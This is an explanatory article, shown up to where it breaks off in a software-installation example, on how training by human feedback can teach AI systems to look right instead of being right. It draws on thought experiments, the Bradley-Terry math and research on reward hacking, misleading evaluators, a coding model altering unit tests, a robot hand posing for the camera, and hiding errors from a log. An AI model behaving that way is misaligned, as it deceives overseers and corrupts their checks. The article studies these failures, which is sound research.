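# When AI systems trained on human judgement learn to look right instead of being right

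## How AI systems learn from human judgement, and the older smiley-face examples

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the system to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This lets developers teach tasks that nobody knows how to define in code, such as giving a helpful answer, and most chatbots are trained partly this way. But people can misjudge outputs, so the system can learn to produce work that looks good to them instead of work that is good.

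Three examples recur in discussions of this weakness, and they differ greatly in strength as evidence. The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object is an anecdote. The finding that language models became more convincing without becoming more correct comes from a disputed experiment. The diamond vault whose camera shows a false picture is a thought experiment. All three reflect a worry that arose before anyone trained large systems on human feedback, which is that a machine meant to make people happy would produce only smiles.

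### Machines that make people smile

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted future machines to value human happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, arguing that rules are always ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could find the loopholes. He proposed a two-stage design. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then use what those machines had learned to reward more powerful machines, positively when people are happy and negatively when they are not. Hibbard saw a danger in reducing happiness to one number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might score higher if unhappy people died.

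The tiny smiley face example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI that is trained to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also imagined an AI that is rewarded when people press a button to show they are pleased, and that fills the solar system with ever larger stored numbers for its total reward. Two years later, he used the smiley-face example to criticize Hibbard by name, asking in a draft book chapter whether under Hibbard's design "the galaxy [would] end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" (quoted in Hibbard, 2006, *Reply to AIRisk*).

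The recogniser has learned from real human faces, and none of its examples show how to classify a drawing of a face a few molecules wide. If it counts the drawing as a smile, a machine that can make such drawings can get far more reward from them than from any number of happy people.

Hibbard thought this absurd because the story needs an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person. His email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) adds that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human. The objection is fair against a crude recogniser, but it conflates telling two pictures apart, which is easy, with deciding which of them counts as what the designers meant. Training examples settle the second question only for the kinds of case they contain. A system could correctly represent that a molecular drawing is not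 a person and still have a reward that counts it. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) makes the point through David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", since an accurate picture of the world does not determine what to prefer. In this later version of the story, the AI at first makes real people smile, which its developers take as confirmation of the method, and it makes smiley faces only once it has the technology to do so.

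By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2004 version, which the email quotes, the recogniser never stops learning, and people's agreement keeps correcting what it counts as happiness. This helps because people can object to a strange new kind of "smile" when it first appears. But the design then depends on expressions of agreement, which a capable machine might also find ways to produce.

The version most readers know comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As John Danaher retells it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile and expect it to tell jokes. Instead, it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. If the programmers add a rule against interfering directly with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make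 people happy, the AI could meet it by putting electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, which Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, explains as finding "literally correct but unintended ways" to fulfil a goal, as genies do in fairy tales.

The error enters at different points in the two smile stories, though people often tell them as one. Bostrom's programmers write the goal down in words that permit something they did not mean, while Yudkowsky's AI learns the wrong goal from human expressions. Neither disaster depends on fooling anybody, since anyone who saw the paralysed faces would know that something had gone wrong. Both stories are thought experiments about machines far more capable than any of their time, so they can show that a goal is badly chosen but not how often real training produces such a goal.

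### Learning the goal from people's choices

When a goal is hard to write down, one remedy is to have the system learn it. As Petersen notes, Bostrom judged a complete hand-coded statement of human values "hopelessly out of reach" and looked to systems that would learn their goals. Engineers had the same difficulty with much simpler tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows the right one. A rough formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies it without doing what its writer wanted. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents removing hand-written goals as a step towards safe AI for this reason.

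With human feedback, a person only has to recognise a good result on sight. Bostrom's programmers had to think of facial paralysis in order to forbid it, but an evaluator (a person whose judgement developers use to train or test a system) could compare two clips and prefer the one without the paralysed faces. Training would then lower the reward for that behaviour and, with luck, for others like it.

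### The procedure

The system in training is the policy, a rule that maps situations to actions or outputs. The model that predicts how evaluators would rate an output, and so supplies the reward, is the reward model. Training goes round a loop:

1. The policy produces outputs and an evaluator compares two of them. In the 2017 work these were video clips one to two seconds long; for a chatbot they are two answers to the same question. The evaluator picks one, declares a tie, or gives up on the pair, in which case the researchers discard it.
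2. Developers fit the reward model to the choices. It assigns each output a number, r, and fitting adjusts the model until the outputs that people chose tend to have the higher numbers.
3. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of reward, changes the policy so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. No person looks at most of these outputs.
4. The changed policy behaves in new ways, evaluators compare samples of the new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

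Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. To turn comparisons into numbers they used a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as a's lead grows. (For a video clip, r is the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip.)

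Suppose the reward model gives answer a a score of 2.0 and answer b a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that an evaluator will choose a 82% of the time. Fitting penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual choice. If the evaluator picks a, the penalty is 0.20. If the evaluator picks b, the penalty is 1.70, and the adjustment pulls the two scores together or reverses their order. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. A high score therefore means that people would choose the answer over the alternatives, and does not independently measure its quality.

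Real evaluators are noisy. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, two hired raters agreed only about 73% of the time, according to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise by assuming that an evaluator answers at random one time in ten, which lowers the 82% above to 79% and caps every prediction at 95%. That assumption covers slips of attention but not a mistake that most evaluators make in the same direction. Such a mistake looks exactly like a preference in the comparison data, so the reward model learns it as one.

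### The 2017 experiment

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings before 2017, but the OpenAI and DeepMind team scaled the approach up to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. They tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with the true score hidden from the system. For most of the robotics tasks, contractors new to the work read a sentence or two about the goal and then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with full access to the score. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. On Qbert, the system never beat the first level with real human feedback, which the researchers thought might be because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

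People were most impressed by how little human feedback the method needed. Evaluators gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the share that a person had to review at around 0.1%.

No standard reward exists for a backflip, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the move from about 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took people less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The robot they trained on it also flipped, but less elegantly.

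The backflip is weaker evidence than the game results in one respect. On Atari, the team could compare what evaluators had taught the system with the actual score. For the backflip, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by watching the videos. This hardly matters for a backflip, which anyone can judge at a glance. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the method is useful in practice precisely where no score exists. In those cases, the people checking the result have much the same view of it as the people who trained the system.

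One failure in the same experiments bears on the argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to keep the ball in play in Pong for extremely long rallies instead of scoring. Leike and colleagues explain that the policy reaches situations nobody has rated, the reward model overestimates the reward there, and training pushes the policy towards the overrated behaviour. As in the molecular smiley face example, a learned reward is applied to a case outside its examples. The team fixed the problem by continuing to ask people for comparisons as the behaviour changed, which is close to Hibbard's 2004 revision. This worked on Pong because a person who sees an endless rally can tell that it is not good play.

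### Feedback in training today

Within a few years, researchers were applying the method to text. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reports that its models wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had learned only from examples. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls RLHF the dominant way of using annotators' preferences to align language models, though related methods are becoming more common. One of them, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

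The evaluators are now a large and varied workforce. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes reporters who do this work, one of them for Meta. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI also uses human trainers, under a headline accusing them of cheating with AI. If they did, some of the human feedback OpenAI paid for came from another model.

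Developers also use AI feedback on purpose. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares answers against a list of written principles, and its judgements replace a person's. For mathematics and programming, developers rely on automatic checks, in which a computer compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. These checks work only where a computer can test the result. For a policy memo or a piece of medical advice, the reward still has to come from the judgement of a person or an AI. Leading developers publish little about how much they use each kind of feedback.

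How much a mistake in that opinion matters depends on what the opinion is used for. Coyne distinguishes cases where annotators stand in for the designers, give evidence about some fact, or decide a question with the authority of a representative group. A representative group choosing between a formal and a chatty tone may have no fact to get wrong, but annotators choosing between two answers to a factual question can pick a false one.

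In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI conceded that the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct, and mentioned a robot hand that had tricked its evaluators. A year earlier, Petersen had imagined a paperclip-making machine that is rewarded when a camera shows a large pile of paperclips, and that learns to stare at photographs of paperclips. Human feedback replaces the camera with a person, who notices far more and can change the verdict. But the reward still depends on what that person believes about the work, and the comparison formula has no term for whether the belief is true. This leaves open what a policy will learn when changing the evaluator's belief is easier than doing the task.

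## What makes something an appearance-over-substance exploit

When changing the evaluator's belief is easier than doing the task, a policy may learn an appearance-over-substance exploit. This is behaviour that wins approval by making evaluators misjudge the work, without a matching gain in what the developers wanted. To recognise one, it helps to keep apart three quantities that people often lump together as "reward". Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, define each as a function that takes a task and an output and returns a number:

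- The true reward is what developers want, such as a correct program. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- The human rating is what individual evaluators approve, usually in limited time. It carries their shortcuts and oversights with it.
- The training reward is the cheap automatic stand-in for the rating that training optimises, usually a reward model's score.

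In one programming task, a program earned a true reward of 1 if it passed every test in a benchmark, and a training reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests. A student with ten minutes to decide provided the human rating.

A reward model's score can differ from the quality of the work because the model mispredicts what people would say about it, or because people misjudge it. An appearance-over-substance exploit always involves people misjudging the work.

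### The test

To test for an exploit, researchers compare a system before and after training on tasks where they can establish the true reward independently. Training has produced an exploit if three things happen together:

1. Evaluators approve more of the outputs.
2. The true reward does not keep pace.
3. Evaluators make more mistakes, and the extra mistakes favour the system.

The usual measure of mistakes in the system's favour is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct:

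false positive rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

A rise in evaluators' overall error rate is not enough to identify an exploit, because the rate also rises when evaluators start rejecting good work, which doesn't benefit the system. Wen and colleagues looked for approval growing out of proportion to correctness, along with increases in both evaluation errors and false positives, in which evaluators accept incorrect work.

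The test requires a known right answer, so researchers can run it on exam questions and benchmark programs but not on work whose quality nobody can establish, where the exploit would do the most damage.

### Failures that look similar

Appearance-over-substance exploits are one kind of reward hacking, which means scoring high on the training reward without achieving what that reward was meant to measure. Reward hacking often fools nobody. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored on average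 20% more than human players, although anyone watching could see that it was not racing.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reports a similar result for text. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model to maximise ROUGE, an automatic score that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. It beat the other models on two versions of the score. Five people then rated each summary of 100 articles, without knowing which model had written it. The raters found the high-scoring model's summaries the least readable.

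People recognised both failures, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. An appearance-over-substance exploit is reward hacking that human judgement fails to catch. Wen and colleagues argue that it is also harder to learn, because the policy trains on the reward and never encounters the people who will later check its work. A trick that fools the reward model must also fool those people. This can happen if the reward model has picked up a human weakness, such as a tendency to trust confident rhetoric.

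An honest error, such as getting an obscure date wrong, may well fool an evaluator, and some wrong answers look right by chance before any training on ratings. Such answers are evidence of an exploit only if training makes them more common or more convincing because evaluators approve of them.

Flattery can inflate a rating without giving the evaluator a false belief about the work. An evaluator may know exactly how good an answer is and still score it higher because it opens with praise for the question. Agreement is more dangerous than praise, because if a chatbot endorses a user's faulty proof, the user may believe that the proof is sound and that the chatbot checked it properly.

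Finally, a system might interfere with the instruments. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding model that alters its unit tests so that they pass. This makes the reading itself false, and if a computer assigns the reward, no person needs to be deceived. In an appearance-over-substance exploit, a person draws the wrong conclusion from what the instruments show, even though they may all be working properly. The two can overlap. In one of the stories that Roger and colleagues generated for their tests, an AI with a profit target plans to forge the company's bank website so that an auditor will think it has made the money. A system that learned to do this would be tampering with a measurement in order to mislead a person.

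### Borderline cases

Whether a correct answer with an invented citation counts as an exploit depends on what the true reward includes. Wen and colleagues scored only the option the model chose in their question-answering task. A right answer supported by an invented quotation therefore counted as a success, and an evaluator who believed the quotation was not recorded as making an error. For a lawyer, the citation is part of the work, so the same answer would be defective and an evaluator who approved it would be mistaken. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, lists fake cases and statutes among the tricks that make a legal answer look authoritative, along with real citations that do not support the point. The stricter standard seems better for most purposes, because people rely on citations and training that rewards invented evidence for right answers will encourage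 it for wrong ones too.

Tidy formatting on a weak argument is harder to classify, since a clear layout is useful in itself. If evaluators prefer the tidy version because it is easier to read, and can still see that the argument is weak, they have made no mistake. The formatting is an exploit if headings and bullet points make them think the argument is stronger than it is. Researchers could check by giving one group the formatted text and another the same words in plain paragraphs, then asking both groups to rate only the strength of the argument.

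Padding is also hard to classify. Wen and colleagues describe a model that learned from Stack Exchange upvotes to write longer but worse answers, and they class it as non-misleading. Yet they also list verbosity among the features that lead people to approve flawed answers.

An output can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *HARVE* includes answers that drop the caveats a legal question needs. Every remaining sentence may be true, but the reader still comes away too confident. Philosophers call the deliberate human version a palter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. Checking each statement for truth would miss this kind of omission. The test for an exploit would catch it, as long as the true reward accounts for how confident the reader should be.

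### How selection by approval spreads polish

An invented example shows how some parts of the three-part test can be met without the others. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are correct, 50% are wrong and rough, and 20% are wrong and polished. Evaluators approve 80% of the correct outputs, 30% of the rough ones and 70% of the polished ones. We can treat one round of training as a reweighting that multiplies each share by its approval rate, then divides by the sum of those products, 0.53, so that the new shares add up to 100%.

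| Kind of output | Share before | Approval rate | Share × approval | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 45.3% |
| Wrong and rough | 50% | 30% | 0.15 | 28.3% |
| Wrong and polished | 20% | 70% | 0.14 | 26.4% |

The model has improved a great deal, with the share of wrong outputs falling from 70% to 54.7%. But the mistakes that remain are harder to catch because more of them are polished. Before the round, evaluators wrongly accepted 29% of all outputs, a false positive rate of about 41% (0.29 / 0.70). Afterwards they wrongly accepted 27.0%, a rate of about 49% (0.270 / 0.547).

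This round does not meet the test for an exploit. The true reward, measured as the share of correct outputs, rose by 15 percentage points, more than the 10-point rise in approval from 53% to 63%. Wrongly accepted outputs fell slightly, from 29% to 27% of all outputs. A rising false positive rate is a warning sign, but it can occur while a model is improving.

The false positive rate can rise even when no mistake has become more convincing. If training corrected half of the rough answers and changed nothing else, the rate would rise from 41% to 48% because fewer obvious mistakes would remain. Wen and colleagues guard against this by counting false positives only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

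The reweighting follows a rule from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In this setting, the change in any trait's share equals the covariance between that trait and approval, divided by average approval. For polished errors:

(0.14 − 0.53 × 0.20) / 0.53 = 0.064

That is the rise of 6.4 percentage points in the table. Polished errors spread because their approval rate of 70% is above the average of 53%, although nobody set out to reward them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same equation to track traits that spread during a language model's training even though they are not the target of the reward.

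Average approval rises as the outputs improve, passing 70% after two rounds. Evaluators accept 70% of polished errors, so the share of these errors then begins to shrink. After ten rounds, about 85% of outputs are correct and nearly all the rest are polished errors. Correct work predominates in the long run here because it has the highest approval rate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sums up this kind of selection as "Grow what is above average" and connects it to several standard learning rules, which follow the same dynamics when each learning step is very small.

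Polished but incorrect outputs eventually displace correct ones if evaluators approve them more often. If their approval rate is 90% instead of 70% and nothing else changes, the share of correct outputs still climbs at first, reaching 49% after three rounds, but then falls to 32% after ten rounds and 4% after thirty. The overall approval rate rises throughout. A developer who checked accuracy after three rounds would see good progress and might decide to continue.

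Polished errors also take over when the model can't produce correct work, even if evaluators would have preferred it, because selection can only amplify outputs that the model already produces. If the original example has no correct outputs but keeps the two kinds of error in the same proportions, polished errors grow from 29% of outputs to 97% after five rounds. Approval rises from 41% to 69%, even though no output is ever correct. If correct outputs are instead very rare, starting at one in a thousand against 20% for polished errors, they need about 40 rounds to catch up.

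This possibility is central to the dispute over the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* objects that the policy in the question-answering task read stories cut so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer.

In real training, a policy can develop new kinds of output beyond the example's three, and developers usually penalise it for drifting too far from where it started, which may keep polished errors from dominating. The example's percentages are therefore not a forecast. The example does show that evaluators can prefer correct work to polished errors and still end up with a model that produces many of them.

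### Is it deception?

Training on human approval reweights a model's outputs, making some more common and others less common. This reweighting includes no representation of the evaluator, and persuasive mistakes can accumulate without any plan to persuade. Whether this is deception depends on whether deception requires intent.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition doesn't require the system to literally have beliefs or goals, because whether AI systems have them is controversial and the risk to people is the same either way. In the two cases where polish wins, the model is deceptive by this definition because it regularly produces false beliefs as a result of training that pursued approval. An occasional honest error would not count. *When Your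 AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition to describe "deceptive inflation", in which a policy earns more apparent reward than another policy while evaluators overestimate its results by more.

Most philosophers define deception more narrowly. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that she deceived him by accident, but many would say only that she misled him. By the traditional definition, a model that has no representation of its evaluator can mislead the evaluator but not deceive them, because it cannot intend to change what they believe.

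Not knowing the truth is a weaker defence against a charge of deception than lacking intent. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Some philosophers say he has deceived her, and have revised the definition of deception so that the deceiver need only lack the belief that the claim is true. A model might likewise argue for an answer without representing whether it is right. Under the revised definition, this would still count as deception if the model had the required intent.

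Computer scientists have tried to define intent through behaviour. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) say that one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. An agent intends an outcome when it would be content with a different policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. In their example, a weak army holds its ground to look strong. The army would rather retreat if the enemy were certain not to attack, so it intends to prevent the attack.

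This test gives different results for the polished errors depending on whether it is applied to the policy and its training process together or to the finished model alone. If approval were guaranteed during training, polish would bring no extra reward and training would no longer favour it. In that sense the policy and its training process, taken together, aim at approval. But a finished model with no representation of its evaluator would go on writing polished answers even if approval were certain, because training gave it that habit and nothing in it would adjust if polish no longer earned extra reward.

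This middle case appears in research on animals. *Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging in wild mice, describes four levels of deception that the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell distinguished, from fixed appearances, such as daisy spots that resemble female flies, to voluntary acts meant to deceive. Between these, Mitchell placed behaviour that an animal learns from its consequences and that deceives unintentionally. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* similarly distinguishes AI systems that learn deceptive behaviour by trial and error from those that target another agent's reasoning.

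Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts that Park's definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse for explaining what a model does. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, but it doesn't choose to hide the trade for the effect this would have. Polished errors differ from the coin flips in an important way, because training favoured them for gaining evaluators' approval. This explains where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't show whether the finished model takes account of what its evaluator knows.

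A developer who only wants to know whether the ratings are reliable does not need to settle this question, because the ratings are wrong either way, but someone trying to detect or remove the behaviour does. Shkolnikov proposes checking whether a system favours falsehood only when it benefits from it. For example, denying a trade that happened protects the gains, but confessing to one that never happened has no such benefit. The equivalent check for polished errors would compare questions whose answers evaluators can verify with questions whose answers they cannot. If the polish is the same on both, the model has probably learned a general style. If it appears mainly where evaluators cannot check, something in the model is responding to what they can see.

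## The simulated robot hand, and what follows when evaluators see only part

The best-known case of a system that exploited what its evaluators could not see involves a simulated robot hand. In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI describes a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects while people judged it on video. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object, and the evaluators mistook this for a grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

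A flat image shows little about distance, so a hand closed around a ball and a hand hovering in front of it can look almost the same. The evaluators had to infer the depth from their own expectations. Researchers use the term partial observability for cases like this, where evaluators see only part of what happened and must infer the rest.

OpenAI describes the episode in three sentences and a short animation. It does not say how often the robot posed, how often people were fooled, how many training runs ended this way, or how well the robot grasped after the lines were added. Without those figures, nobody can check whether approval, true reward and evaluators' mistakes changed as the test for an exploit requires. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the robot could grasp at all. If it couldn't, the pose became more frequent because it looked better than the robot's other failures and there were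 no real grasps for people to prefer. It would be more worrying if the robot could already grasp and human approval trained it to pose instead. The anecdote shows that people's ratings have rewarded a convincing pose at least once, but not how common this is.

A few white lines fixed the problem, but someone had to notice it first. OpenAI does not say how its researchers noticed. They were working in a simulator, which tracks the exact positions of the hand and the object, and anyone who looked from the side would have seen the gap. A person judging a physical robot through one camera has no such record. The fix also depended on a correct diagnosis, because the lines only help with judging depth. Nothing in the training loop would have revealed the exploit, because approval was rising, just as it does when a robot is learning to grasp.

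### Robots judged by AI models

Roboticists now often replace the human judge with a vision-language model, an AI that takes in images and text and can estimate whether a robot has done what it was told. These experiments show what happens when a robot trains on judgements made from camera images, and the researchers also measured the true outcome. Because the judge is a model, the experiments don't show people being fooled.

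*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated nut-assembly task, the AI judge often judged the task complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. In five training runs using these judgements, the robot's rewards rose, but it never completed the task.

The best-documented case is more subtle, because the robot improved at its real task while also learning the wrong one. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A reward model called Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. Before this training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further out. Training raised the rate of correct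 openings by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of these failures by 10.9.

To find out whether the judge was responsible, Luo and colleagues repeated the training with the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward. Success then rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. They also ran the trained policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training:

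| Training | Correct drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Rewarded by the AI judge | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Rewarded for true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The wrong-drawer rates after the two kinds of training differ by 14.2 points, with an uncertainty of about 10 points either way.

Polished errors spread when their approval rate is above average, and the same explanation applies here. Robometer gave the robot's initial attempts an average score of 0.32. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, almost as high as the 0.64 for correct ones. Most other failures achieved very little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues used the same rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of cubes would go wrong in a stacking task. In the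 arrangement they picked, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two that error disappeared.

Unlike the evaluators of the robot hand, Robometer had the evidence it needed, because its pictures showed which drawer had opened. But it responded to the sight of a drawer being pulled and largely ignored which one the instruction named. This failure would also be harder to notice, since a developer who tracked only the success rate would see that rate rise.

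### Apparent reward

Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what training aims at when the evidence is missing. Let s stand for everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and G(s) for its total true reward. The evaluator sees only O(s), such as the video from one camera. From this the evaluator forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each course of events that might lie behind the picture. The evaluator then rates the attempt by the reward it would have on average under that belief:

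G_obs(s) = the sum, over every possible course of events s′, of B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′)

This is the apparent reward. The evaluator compares attempts by the Bradley–Terry formula, as in ordinary RLHF, but with apparent rewards instead of true ones. The training procedure treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns the apparent reward (plus a constant, which does not affect behaviour). Training then favours the policy with the highest average apparent reward, J_obs, rather than the one with the highest average true reward, J. More comparisons don't help, because the reward model already predicts the evaluator's choices perfectly. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

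This example uses invented numbers to show how this could produce the robot hand's pose. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. A robot that tries to grasp succeeds 60% of the time, and evaluators can see when it fails. A successful grasp and a pose look the same to evaluators, with the hand in front of the object, and when they see this they are 90% sure the robot has grasped the object.

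| | Trying to grasp | Posing |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward, J | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average apparent reward, J_obs | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.9 |
| Average overestimation | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average underestimation | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0 |

Training chooses the pose, which looks good every time, over the attempt, which looks good only when it works.

More sceptical evaluators would not change this. Posing would score 0.5 and trying 0.3 if they were 50% sure of a grasp, or 0.1 and 0.06 if they were 10% sure. Lang and colleagues prove a more general version with an example in which two actions look alike and the better one occasionally fails in a visible way. Training does not select the best action, whichever picture evaluators prefer. If they prefer the ambiguous picture, training selects the action that produces it most reliably, and if they prefer the visible alternative, it selects that instead.

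The white lines worked by making a real grasp look different from a pose. Suppose that with the lines, evaluators were 95% sure when they saw a real grasp. If the robot's attempts succeeded 60% of the time, trying would score 0.57, and posing would lose as long as evaluators were less than 57% sure that a pose was a grasp. A fairly crude depth cue could achieve that. But if attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, trying would score 0.095, and evaluators' confidence in a pose would have to fall below 9.5%. The harder the task, the better evaluators have to be at recognising a fake, because trying scores lower.

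### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The errors in the table have exact definitions. For a single attempt, the overestimation error is the amount by which apparent reward exceeds true reward, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging each error over everything a policy does gives one figure of each kind for the policy. Lang and colleagues then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one, and define two ways of going wrong:

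- Deceptive inflation, as introduced earlier, combines a higher average overestimation error with a higher average apparent reward.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower average true reward.

Giving evaluators a more accurate picture is normally good, but in overjustification the AI system gives up too much to do it. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser ends up better informed, but they never discuss what to do next.

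Deceptive inflation doesn't require true reward to fall. If a robot learns to open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often, and the judge approves of both, the robot can meet the definition while getting better at its task.

The paper's main result on these failures, Theorem 4.5, assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Under that assumption, any policy that RLHF would choose but that is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that RLHF would not choose. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, RLHF would choose a policy with the highest possible average apparent reward.

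The proof is short. In any single attempt, at least one of the two errors is zero, so overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent reward minus true reward. The same holds for the averages:

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy RLHF chooses has higher apparent reward and lower true reward than the truly best policy, so switching to it increases the right-hand side. The left-hand side must increase too, so either overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because apparent reward has also risen. If underestimation falls, the policy meets the definition of overjustification, because true reward has also fallen.

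With the robot hand, switching from trying to posing raises the right-hand side from −0.06 to 0.9. Of this 0.96 increase, 0.90 comes from overestimation and 0.06 from underestimation falling to 0. Posing therefore meets both definitions. But underestimation disappears because there are no longer any real grasps to underestimate. The label "overjustification" can thus apply to a policy that does nothing to inform evaluators, and the sizes of the two errors are more informative about what went wrong than the labels are.

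The theorem classifies failures but does not measure how often RLHF fails or how much true reward it loses. Lang and colleagues also construct cases in which evaluators overestimate the best available policy, and others in which they underestimate a poor one. The size of evaluators' mistakes therefore does not measure the harm those mistakes cause.

### Hiding errors during a software installation

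Lang and colleagues' main examples concern an AI assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log of messages. The assistant first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also set the installation command to discard error messages. A failure then leaves no trace in the log but subtracts a further r points, because the user dislikes having errors hidden.

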